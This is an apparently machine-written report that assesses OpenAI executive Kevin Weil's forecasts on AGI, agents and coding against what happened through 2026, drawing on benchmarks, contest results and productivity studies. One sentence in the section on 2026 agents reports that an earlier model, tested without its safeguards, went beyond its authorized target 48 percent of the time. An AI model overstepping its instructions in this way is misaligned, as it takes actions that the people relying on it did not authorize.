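# Kevin Weil's forecasts on AGI, AI agents, coding and science, and how they turned out

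## Who Kevin Weil is and how he spoke about AGI

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who became chief product officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024, later ran its science group, and left in April 2026. In interviews during those two years, he said he expected AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software or the web) to go mainstream in 2025, and AI to pass human programmers the same year. He also expected models to keep improving within months, and thought AI would change science in 2026 the way it had changed software in 2025. He was much vaguer about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he described as a direction and a product but hardly ever gave a date for. Building AGI is OpenAI's stated purpose, and its charter defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

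### Career

Weil told the podcast Accelerate Science Now, in *EP 15* (2026), that he went from Harvard to Stanford to do theoretical particle physics and began to worry that he might work for 40 years without changing anything. He dropped out of his PhD after he met his future wife, who worked at start-ups, and learned that he could write code one day and reach a million people the next. He then ran product at Twitter and later Instagram, co-founded Facebook's Libra cryptocurrency, and became president for product and business at Planet Labs, whose roughly 200 satellites photograph the whole Earth every day.

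Weil led the OpenAI teams that turned the company's models into ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the interface other companies use to build on those models, according to his speaker biography in Webex's *Discovery & AI*. In 2025 he moved to the research side and started OpenAI for Science, a group meant to speed up research with AI. His last day was April 17, 2026. In a farewell post quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*, he wrote that the group was "being decentralized into other research teams." OpenAI also dropped Prism, the writing tool for scientists that it had launched in January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that the head of OpenAI's video app Sora left the same day. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported a third departure and described OpenAI as shutting down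 "side quests" to concentrate on business customers.

### What he could see and what he stood to gain

As OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil worked with models that the public had not seen and knew which products were coming. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5, he told Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin on the Moonshots podcast that the company had in-house work ahead of anything it had launched, though much of it was still at the research stage.

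That interview is the fullest account of Weil's views on AGI, but its transcripts don't reliably show who is speaking. *moonshots ep189 openai insider gpt5 transcript* (Moonshots Podcast, 2025) was generated automatically and has no speaker names. *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* (Diamandis, 2025) has names but often swaps host and guest. For example, it attributes to Diamandis a remark about seeing a new model's abilities come "through the mist." The speaker was almost certainly Weil, since the remark is about working at OpenAI and Weil had used the same image on stage the previous October.

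Weil interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the company's developer day in 2024. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, transcribed the session. Weil said that even insiders get little notice of what a new model will do well. Staff may know that an ability is coming without knowing whether the next model will get it right 90 percent of the time or 99 percent, and the difference determines what kind of product they can build. They were sure they would reach 99 percent but did not know when. A business customer had recently asked him for 60 days' warning of each launch, and Weil replied that he wanted that too.

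So Weil knew a good deal from his job about what OpenAI was about to sell, but less about which year a given ability would become reliable. His forecasts deserve more trust about upcoming products than about timing.

He also had reasons to sound optimistic. When he left, OpenAI had about $25 billion in annualized revenue and projected losses of $14 billion, according to The Next Web. A company in that position needs investors, engineers and developers to believe its next models will be much better than its current ones. Parts of the Moonshots interview were more or less a recruiting pitch. Weil said that plenty of companies pay researchers well, but people who want one that is "maniacally focused on getting to AGI" work at OpenAI. He also said that Google had many products to look after, whereas building AGI was "existential" for OpenAI.

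The enthusiasm sometimes ran ahead of the facts. OpenAI executives had to delete posts that wrongly credited GPT-5 with solving open problems in mathematics, and The Decoder found Weil striking a humbler tone in January 2026. Still, a motive to be optimistic doesn't make a forecast wrong, and his job cannot be the whole explanation. In June 2026, two months after he left, Weil (2026), in *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge*, was still telling an audience at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that models were starting to solve problems beyond what humans know. (He may of course have kept shares in OpenAI.)

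### AGI and the words around it

On Moonshots, Weil said that one of the ways OpenAI defines AGI is whether a system can do economically valuable tasks, the things a doctor, a lawyer or a banker does every day. Taken literally, this is looser than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to work with a high degree of autonomy and do most such work better than people.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI much more strictly than Weil does. He requires a system to have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. The system would also have to come up with important conjectures of its own, not just prove other people's. A model could meet Weil's description years before it met Hassabis's.

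At the developer day, Altman proposed five levels to use in place of the term AGI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. A chatbot answers questions. A reasoner, or reasoning model, is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Agents also take actions. Innovators would speed up scientific discovery, and organizations would do the work of a whole company. Altman thought OpenAI had reached the second level with o1, its first reasoning model. On Moonshots, Weil explained reasoning by describing how people solve a crossword. You try a word, see that it clashes with another, drop it and try again, and OpenAI had taught o1 to do something similar.

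Researchers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Weil said that by August 2025 models had come close to the top score on almost all of the established ones. OpenAI was turning to tasks such as building a financial model for a company, which are hard to grade because, unlike a math problem with one right answer, they can be done well in many different ways. This is a problem for anyone who defines AGI by economic work, because graders are most likely to disagree on the tests that would show it had arrived.

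### A path and a product

Weil's most direct statement on Moonshots was that people work at OpenAI "because we want to build AGI and we see a path to it." He did not describe the steps or say how long they would take.

When the hosts asked what AGI would look like as a product, Weil said he thought chat would remain, because it mimics the way people communicate and so can handle almost any request. He also expected a model with general intelligence to create an interface on the spot for whatever the user was trying to do. The user would throw the software away afterward, since the model could instantly produce it again. Weil said most emails are mechanical, such as scheduling and routine replies, and he wanted his AI to deal with those before he woke up, leaving him perhaps a sentence to approve or edit. He also wanted it to handle the clicking and waiting that make up much of web browsing.

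The product Weil described is appealing but modest, closer to a very good version of what OpenAI already sold than to AGI as the charter defines it. Weil himself doubted that the email example needed full AGI. Someone could have every convenience on his list while people still did most economically valuable work better than machines.

The hosts tried more than once to get a firmer answer about AGI. One recalled asking why OpenAI did not open an office in Boston, and being told that AGI would be here by the time the building was ready, so it wouldn't matter. Asked whether that matched what he was seeing inside the company, Weil said that OpenAI was "very optimistic" and then talked about the pleasures of working at a whiteboard in the same room. Later someone says that AGI is arguably here already, just unevenly distributed. That would be the boldest claim in the interview if Weil made it,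 but it is unclear from the transcripts who said it. The last question was whether OpenAI had fully reached AGI, and what the designer Jony Ive was making for the company. Weil said he had been waiting to talk about this since they started, everyone laughed, and the episode ended.

Weil has no known forecast that gives a date for AGI. He may have named a year on X or Reddit, but he didn't in the Moonshots interview, though he had the opportunity. His remarks at the developer day suggest a reason. He told Altman that people used to imagine AGI as binary, where you would go to sleep one night without it and wake up the next day with it, but that he didn't think OpenAI saw it that way anymore.

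This gradual picture also supports his view on releasing models. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and Weil took this to mean putting it in people's hands early and often rather than holding a system back until it was finished. His argument was roughly that a company can test a model only in the ways its own staff and contractors think of. Hundreds of millions of users will find other uses and other faults, and what they find improves the next model. At the developer day he credited the thought to Ev Williams, a founder of Twitter, who used to say that however many smart people you have inside your walls, there are far more outside. Weil also supported testing before launch. CEOInterviews.AI's *Kevin Weil* quotes him describing how safety researchers and outside groups attack each model before its release, so that OpenAI would make "more small mistakes rather than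 a big mistake."

This works only if mistakes stay small. If abilities grow smoothly, each release is only a little more dangerous than the last, and users can expose a fault before it becomes disastrous in a stronger model. But if abilities grow in jumps, the first model capable of serious harm may reach the public without any warning signs in the previous one. Altman conceded part of this in the same session. He said that launching o1 with no regard for safety would have had manageable consequences, but that by the time of a model like o3 they would be unacceptable. He also said that an agent that clicks around on someone's computer has to be very reliable.

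### Speaking with and without dates

Altman was bolder than Weil about AGI, and less consistent. Asked at the developer day how close it was, he complained that the word had become overloaded, predicted two years of very steep progress, and guessed that historians would never agree on when the milestone had passed. Three months later, in January 2025, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. In his essay *Three Observations*, he wrote of getting closer to achieving it. That August he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. By the time of the Davos meeting in January 2026, he had said that we were already starting to slip past AGI toward superintelligence, according to the article summarized in Slashdot's *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is*. Between the January 2025 blog post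 and that remark, he never identified a particular system as AGI.

Other people at the company have since come close to doing so. In an August 2026 conversation, its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, argued that society may have crossed into an AGI era without fully noticing (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). The next month, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was not unreasonable to feel that we were now in the AGI era (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

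Some forecasters do give dates. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI might be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027 or not much later, Windows Central reported. Weil was also at Davos that week, and Axios headlined its report on his appearance *OpenAI product chief says world is "on the verge" of AI agents* (2025).

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is far more detailed. It describes step by step how AI could take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Like Amodei, the group describes an event and names a year without relying on the word AGI.

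Weil's refusal to name a year for AGI seems sensible, partly for reasons given by people who share little of his optimism. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. If AGI were such a momentous event, the essay reasons, it should be obvious when someone has built it. On this view, a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on, and a predicted date for it would not mark any particular change. Hassabis and OpenAI's charter also set quite different bars for AGI, which is another reason not to name a year.

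Nobody can prove a speaker wrong about when AGI will arrive if he gives no date. "We see a path to it" would be as true, or as false, whether AGI came in 2026 or in 2060. The AI Futures Project gives dates and has revised them since *AI 2027* came out, so anyone can compare the old dates with the new ones and ask why they moved. A single missed date proves little, since the forecaster may have thought the event only somewhat likely. But across a dozen dated forecasts, a reader can check whether the things a group called likely happened more often than not.

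Weil never tied AGI to a specific task and a year, as he did with agents and programming, where he picked 2025 for both. The vagueness of the term "AGI" is only a partial excuse, because he could have said instead by what year an AI would clear most people's routine email overnight or do a banker's job from start to finish.

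## The forecast that agents would go mainstream in 2025

Weil twice named 2025 as the year for AI agents. In October 2024 he told the Financial Times, in a story that OODA Loop reposted, that 2025 would be the year "agentic systems finally hit the mainstream." He was more specific in Davos on January 21, 2025. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reported that he expected ChatGPT to go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you," such as filling out forms and getting a restaurant reservation. "We're going to be able to do that, no question," he said.

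The Davos version is mostly about what ChatGPT would be able to do. The October version is bolder because it also depends on how millions of people choose to use ChatGPT.

Weil based this forecast on the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI had just widened access to o1, and he said that agents were "going to become possible." An errand on the web takes many steps, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. A reasoning model can back up and try again, as in Weil's crossword comparison. The model behind OpenAI's first web agent took a screenshot, reasoned about what to do next, clicked or typed, and repeated these steps until it had finished or needed the user.

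Weil also expected models to improve quickly. In March 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that OpenAI now produced a new model about every three months, compared with every six to nine months before. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reported that he attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that OpenAI was using to teach models to reason. At that pace, a weak agent released in January would have several chances to improve by December.

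For the forecast to come true, OpenAI or its rivals had to start selling agents, the agents had to do such errands reliably, and ordinary people had to use them. Only the first clearly happened in 2025.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent with its own web browser, two days after Weil spoke in Davos, so he was presumably describing a product he knew was coming. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), only Pro subscribers in the United States could use it at first. It handed control back to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and was supposed to ask before placing an order. It also had trouble with calendars and slideshows.

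Deep research followed on February 2. It reads hundreds of online sources and writes a report in 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI says in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it trained the tool with the same methods as o1. Deep research too began with Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. On February 25, OpenAI extended it to the $20 Plus plan with a limit of 10 queries a month, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Deep research System Card* (2025).

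OpenAI released Codex to programmers on May 16, but Plus subscribers had to wait until June 3. It worked alone on a coding task for 1 to 30 minutes, and users could not correct it along the way. OpenAI told users in *Introducing Codex* (2025) to review everything it wrote before running it.

ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator and deep research, came out on July 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a monthly limit of 400 messages for Pro users and 40 for other paying users. The agent was not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, but by late July people in most other countries could pay $20 a month and use it to plan a dinner party and buy the ingredients. Weil was right that agents would be on sale, although the great majority of ChatGPT's users were on the free plan, which did not include this one.

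### How well the agents worked

When OpenAI released Operator, it published results from a small set of trials in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Operator put a shopping list into a to-do app in all 10 attempts and made a Spotify playlist in all 10, but it found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in only 3 of 10.

The trial closest to booking a restaurant was a search for a London concert hall with 150 seats, on a given day and under a given price. Operator succeeded 8 times out of 10 when the prompt specified the hours and told it to look in the site's filters. Without those hints, which someone booking a table wouldn't expect to have to give, it succeeded 3 times out of 10.

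OpenAI also reported results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on ordinary desktop computers. Its model completed 38.1 percent of them, above the previous best of 22 percent but below the human score of 72.4 percent. The model came closer to the human score on WebArena, which imitates shops, forums and other websites, scoring 58.1 percent compared with 78.2 percent for humans.

ChatGPT agent was better, but people still had to supervise it. On a test of editing real spreadsheets, it scored 45.5 percent, while people scored 71.3 percent. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the writer Cal Newport describes it spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is a single anecdote, chosen because it is funny, but it is relevant because filling out forms was one of Weil's two examples, and forms often have drop-down menus.

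Weil's "no question" suggests that users could hand over a chore and forget about it, which the agents of 2025 did not allow. On a more generous reading, he promised only that ChatGPT would be *able* to do these chores, and Operator could do some of them within two days.

### Who used them

The best usage figures come from The Information, which cited a person with knowledge of the effort. ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly paying users around the time of its launch. That was about 11 percent of ChatGPT's 35 million paying users, but only 0.6 percent of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had wanted 10 percent of weekly users to use the agent. Within a few months, its weekly paying users fell below one million.

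OpenAI's monthly limits can't explain that fall, because they restricted how much each person could use the agent, not how many people could try it. The source attributed the fall to people not quite knowing what to do with a general-purpose agent that browses the web. Unreliability probably mattered too, because an agent saves little effort if you have to watch it buy your groceries.

Evidence on companies is less direct. The Information reported that OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. This suggests that businesses and consumers together bought much less than OpenAI had expected, though $1.4 billion is still a lot for a new kind of product.

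Coding was the exception. According to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), coding agents were not quite good enough to work unsupervised until the last months of 2025. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, other strong models followed, and revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rose sharply. The firm has reasons to tell the story this way, but Newport, a sceptic, also thinks coding agents had become impressive. He complains that nobody built an equivalent for other kinds of work.

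Newport expanded on this in a New Yorker article, *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025*. In a post about the article, he quotes Weil's Davos forecast next to a much bigger one from Altman, who had written that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. "None of that ended up happening," Newport concludes. This is fair to Altman's forecast but too harsh on Weil's, because ChatGPT did start doing things in the real world in 2025, although it was unreliable and few people used it this way.

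### Why Karpathy expected a decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the strongest case against calling 2025 the year of agents. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that it would be the *decade* of agents, though he used Claude Code and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive.

Karpathy, though, used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. He thought the models of the time could not do that job because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what you told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix, but said the number was an intuition from 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

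The disagreement is therefore partly about what "agent" means. In a 2025 post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison wrote that just the day before he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, and then noticed that Karpathy defined the term differently than he did.

Karpathy's other argument applies to agents that run errands as well as those that work as employees. In about 2014 he took a perfect ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto and thought self-driving was very close. Progress after that was a "march of nines." A demo that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two, 99.9 percent is three, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and his team got through perhaps two or three nines in those five years, a pace that would give four to six in a decade.

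Extra nines of reliability matter so much for agents because errors compound across steps. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of completing a 20-step errand without a mistake. At 99 percent per step, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
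| 95% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

To have the same odds of finishing a task ten times as long, an agent needs roughly one more nine of reliability at each step, such as 99.9% instead of 99%. So an agent that books tables well may still be hopeless at an intern's job, and a good demo of it booking a table is weak evidence that it can do that job.

The table is too pessimistic in one way, because it counts any errand with a mistake as a failure. A person who clicks on the wrong date can click again. If an agent gets 95 percent of steps right and corrects half of its mistakes, its effective rate is 97.5 percent and it finishes the 20-step errand 60 percent of the time. Weil hoped reasoning would bring this benefit.

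Each nine also doesn't necessarily take the same *time*. Patel pointed out that self-driving teams had spent years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now largely provide without that work. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they provide, but he agreed that software can change and spread far faster than anything physical. He also said that progress is slowest where failure has serious consequences, and that many tasks don't carry that risk. A wrong restaurant booking is a nuisance, but a wrong bank transfer is worse, and OpenAI trained its agents to refuse to make bank transfers.

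Newport writes that Karpathy "implicitly agreed" with Gary Marcus, a critic who thinks language models will never make good agents. Newport is treating Karpathy's estimate of ten years as much the same as never, but Karpathy called the problems tractable and described himself as optimistic.

### What the agents of 2026 can do

Computer use improved much faster than Karpathy's decade would suggest. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Leaderboard* has Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7 percent, a hair above the human score, and gentic.news, another site that collects results, dates a roughly human-level score by an Anthropic model to February 2026. So agents caught up with people on this benchmark a few weeks after Weil's year had ended. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 percent, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). (The newer scores come from a corrected version of the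 test, in which XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems, so they are not strictly comparable with the 38.1 percent of January 2025.)

The same progress looks slower when reliability is counted in nines (90 percent, 99 percent and so on), because a model that succeeds 86 percent of the time is still short of the first. But people fail more than a quarter of OSWorld's tasks and can still book restaurants, so the benchmark is probably harder than most errands.

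By September 2026 OpenAI was advertising a model for the kind of errands Weil had talked about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms, a US tax return and an appointment at the motor vehicle office among the tasks the model can handle. The model can also organize a calendar, which Operator had trouble with.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would overstep its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time. Astra did so in none of the cases. People who give an agent access to their email need it to stay within its instructions as much as they need it to finish the job.

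It is less clear how well agents handle longer tasks. *OSWorld2.0* introduced a harder benchmark of 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 percent for Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That score probably includes partial credit, since Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that workflows have an average of about 27 checkpoints and that even the best models score low when they must pass every one.

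In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of them met the standard the group expects of an employee. Karpathy's claim about agents as employees has therefore held for the first of its ten years, but he seems to have been wrong about how long agents would take to learn to use a computer.

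Weil's own experience with agents was in coding. In a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, he describes closing his laptop for a meeting and realizing he had "wasted an hour" because he hadn't first set Codex to work. Before bed, he would look for a really hard task that it could work on for ten hours. He said people who were good at this kept three or four jobs running at once.

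Weil may have said this while he still worked at OpenAI. The write-up gives his OpenAI title, places the talk "earlier this month" and quotes him saying "we" about the company. A video of what appears to be the same talk introduces him as a former executive, but it was posted on June 26, 2026. Most likely, he spoke before he left on April 17 and the video came out later. If so, he still had a commercial interest in promoting OpenAI's products when he spoke.

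Even so, ten hours is much longer than the 1 to 30 minutes that Codex tasks took in May 2025. Weil didn't say how often the overnight work was good. Coding is easier for an agent to check than restaurant booking, because Codex can run tests, see what failed and try again until they pass. An agent on a booking site often has no way to check its work before it commits the user to a booking.

For programmers, agents became mainstream around the end of 2025, about when Weil said they would. For everyone else, the earliest plausible year is 2026, when agents became good enough at short computer tasks to be worth the trouble. It is unclear whether most people now use them for errands. The Information's count of ChatGPT agent users covers only 2025, and OpenAI could not have predicted from good scores alone that three quarters of those users would leave.

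## The forecast that AI would pass human programmers in 2025

In March 2025 Weil appeared on Overpowered, an Indian YouTube show presented by Varun Mayya and Tanmay Bhat. Mayya said Anthropic had claimed that functional code would be 99 percent automated by 2027, and asked Weil for a realistic date. Weil said he would be surprised if it took until 2027, according to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*.

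He also forecast that AI would pass humans at competitive programming, in which people write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit and a computer scores them. Business Today's *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'* quotes him saying that 2025 was the year AI would become better than humans at this "forever," as computers had at multiplication and chess.

Weil's forecast about programming contests was for the end of 2025. He said only that coding would be automated sooner than 2027, so that forecast had until the end of 2026. The show's title for the video, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *OpenAI CPO Reveals Coding Will Be Automated THIS YEAR*, applied the 2025 date to the second forecast as well.

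Weil was partly to blame for the confusion. He first limited his claim to "competitive coding benchmarks," but then said 2025 would be the year AI got better than humans at *programming* forever. He then talked about how much people could do if they no longer had to be engineers to create software, an ability they don't gain when AI wins coding contests.

Weil linked the two because, he said, good code takes reasoning, so better reasoning models would write better code. That is a reason to expect progress on both, but not to expect AI to pass humans at both in the same year.

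### The ranks Weil quoted

As evidence, Weil cited OpenAI models' world rankings in competitive programming. He said o1-preview ranked about millionth, o1 was in the top 1,000, and o3, which was coming soon, was 175th. He also said the models OpenAI was starting to train after o3 were already better.

OpenAI had published its models' ratings on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and ranks entrants, a month earlier in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The last column below is a rough calculation of each model's rank, assuming that o3's 175th place and its percentile refer to the same group of people.

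| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile | Rank according to Weil | Rank implied by the percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | about 1,000,000th | about 33,000th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | top 1,000 | about 10,000th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 175th | 175th |

Only the rank for o3 matches. If 175th place is in the top 0.2 percent, the ranking contains roughly 90,000 people, so it has no millionth place. Weil also made o1 look about ten times better than it was, although OpenAI had placed it in the 89th percentile in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

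The corrected ranks support Weil's forecast better than the ones he gave. In his version, most of the progress came between o1-preview and o1, and o3 added comparatively little. In OpenAI's figures, o3 improved on o1 by far more than o1 had improved on o1-preview, which is a better reason to expect o3's successors to reach the top.

Weil also said that, with 30 to 40 million programmers in the world, being the millionth best puts you in the "top 2-3%." The division is right, but a contest ranking includes only people who enter contests, and most programmers don't. Among those who do, o1-preview was in the top 38 percent. It might well have beaten most of the others at contest problems, since they have never practised them. But an engineer who has maintained a bank's payment system for ten years could do badly in a contest and still be much better at that job than a contest champion.

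Even o3's rank needs some qualification. OpenAI simulated past contests instead of entering live ones. The system wrote 1,162 solutions to each problem, and a scoring function that OpenAI had trained chose which to submit, up to a maximum of 10. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 solutions were right, and o3 still got credit for solving it. This was a much more expensive way to use the model than asking it once. (OpenAI did give up one advantage, by scoring o3 as if it had worked at the speed of a typical human who solved the same problem.)

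The paper also states that the best human competitors "remain much stronger than o3" and that the very best solve over 85 percent of problems. For Weil to be right, a model from OpenAI or a rival had to overtake them in about nine months.

### The contests of 2025

The first big test after the interview was the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July, an annual event for some of the world's best contest programmers. It has two divisions. In the heuristic division, competitors find the best answer they can to an open-ended problem. The algorithm division requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems.

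Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, won the ten-hour heuristic final. OpenAI's model came second, and GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) put his margin at about 9.5 percent. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

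The next contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. Contestants had six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for solving easier versions, and could submit up to 50 solutions per problem (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). OpenAI's system reached the gold-medal standard but finished behind five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, a version of o1 adapted for the olympiad had scored only 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the field.

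OpenAI's models beat every human team in September at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three share one computer for five hours and get no partial credit. The models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11 and Google's Gemini solved 10. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an unreleased model solved the last and hardest on its ninth submission. The models could run code but had no internet access.

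OpenAI had not trained a model specifically for the ICPC, which makes the result more impressive. But the humans were students, and OpenAI ran several models at once while each team had a single computer. The writer Alberto Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, called the result a clean victory but thought that at least a few dozen people were still better than any AI on Codeforces.

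Codeforces matters most for judging Weil's forecast because the ranks he cited came from it. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) listed ratings of 2708 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2537 for GPT-5, both slightly below the rating OpenAI had reported for o3. These numbers are only roughly comparable. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) appears to give Gemini 3 Pro 2440, which is 268 points lower, so the ratings depend heavily on how a lab runs the test. Still, they are no evidence that a public model had passed the best humans by Weil's deadline.

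### How soon the other contests fell

In February 2026 Google announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, far above any rating reported in December. Google calculated it from one attempt at each of 222 past problems, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026).

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in mid-2026 and won both divisions. For the heuristic final, the organizers had picked a problem meant to favor humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. In the algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. None of the 12 human finalists solved two of those problems.

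The algorithm final also shows roughly when AI got this good. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. Six months earlier was around the turn of the year, when Weil's forecast fell due.

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran an NVIDIA system on the new olympiad problems before their public release. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human. They kept to the contestants' time and submission limits, but the run was unofficial and nobody from the olympiad supervised it.

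| Contest or rating | Best AI result in 2025 | When AI first beat every human |
|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals | First | September 2025 |
| Informatics olympiad | Sixth | August 2026 (unofficial) |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Second | Mid-2026 |
| AtCoder algorithm final | Did not compete | Mid-2026 |
| Codeforces | Behind a few dozen people | Unclear |

Weil was therefore right about the ICPC by his deadline, but his forecast was seven or eight months too early for the olympiad and AtCoder. Passing humans "forever" also requires more than one win. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, strong players could still win games against the best programs for several years. The ICPC result was not enough by that standard, and mid-2026 is a better date for AI passing humans at contests. Weil's forecast was slightly too early, but it was much closer than a cautious reader of OpenAI's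 own paper would probably have guessed in March 2025.

### Whether AI sped up working programmers

The best early evidence on ordinary programming work went against Weil's forecast. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial run from February to June 2025 by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

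METR started a larger trial that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The real speedup was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Others declined to take part at all. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

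METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because AI can speed up work that was hardly worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was phrased. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged such gains before.

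These studies suggest that AI slowed down some expert programmers in early 2025 but was helping most of them by early 2026. But even a programmer who produces twice as much with AI is still doing the job, so these gains fall well short of automation.

### How much of the code AI writes

AI's share of the code is closer to what Mayya had asked about. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Platformer around the end of May 2026 that Claude Code had written 100 percent of its own code for more than six months (*Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*). He said he hadn't written a line himself in that time.

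If that is right, AI began *writing* all the code for at least one major product at a leading lab in about November 2025. The show's title, though exaggerated, was roughly accurate for that product.

Cherny asked a couple of hundred people at the startup program Y Combinator whether AI wrote all their code, and half raised their hands. Only one said that AI wrote none of it. But METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub at only about 4 percent in February 2026. That figure understates AI's share because it leaves out other tools, though it still shows how unusual Cherny's team was.

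Cherny sells a coding agent and has every reason to promote it, but he said coding was solved only for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple codebases. Large organizations such as NASA have much bigger and more complicated codebases, where the model still makes mistakes. With a few weeks of 2026 left, Weil's forecast of "sooner" than 2027 holds for Cherny's team and many start-ups, but there is no good evidence that AI writes 99 percent of functional code everywhere.

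### What was left for people to do

Weil told Overpowered that people would still have to understand which problems to solve and where to focus. He expected them to become managers of "AI employees" that did much of the basic work.

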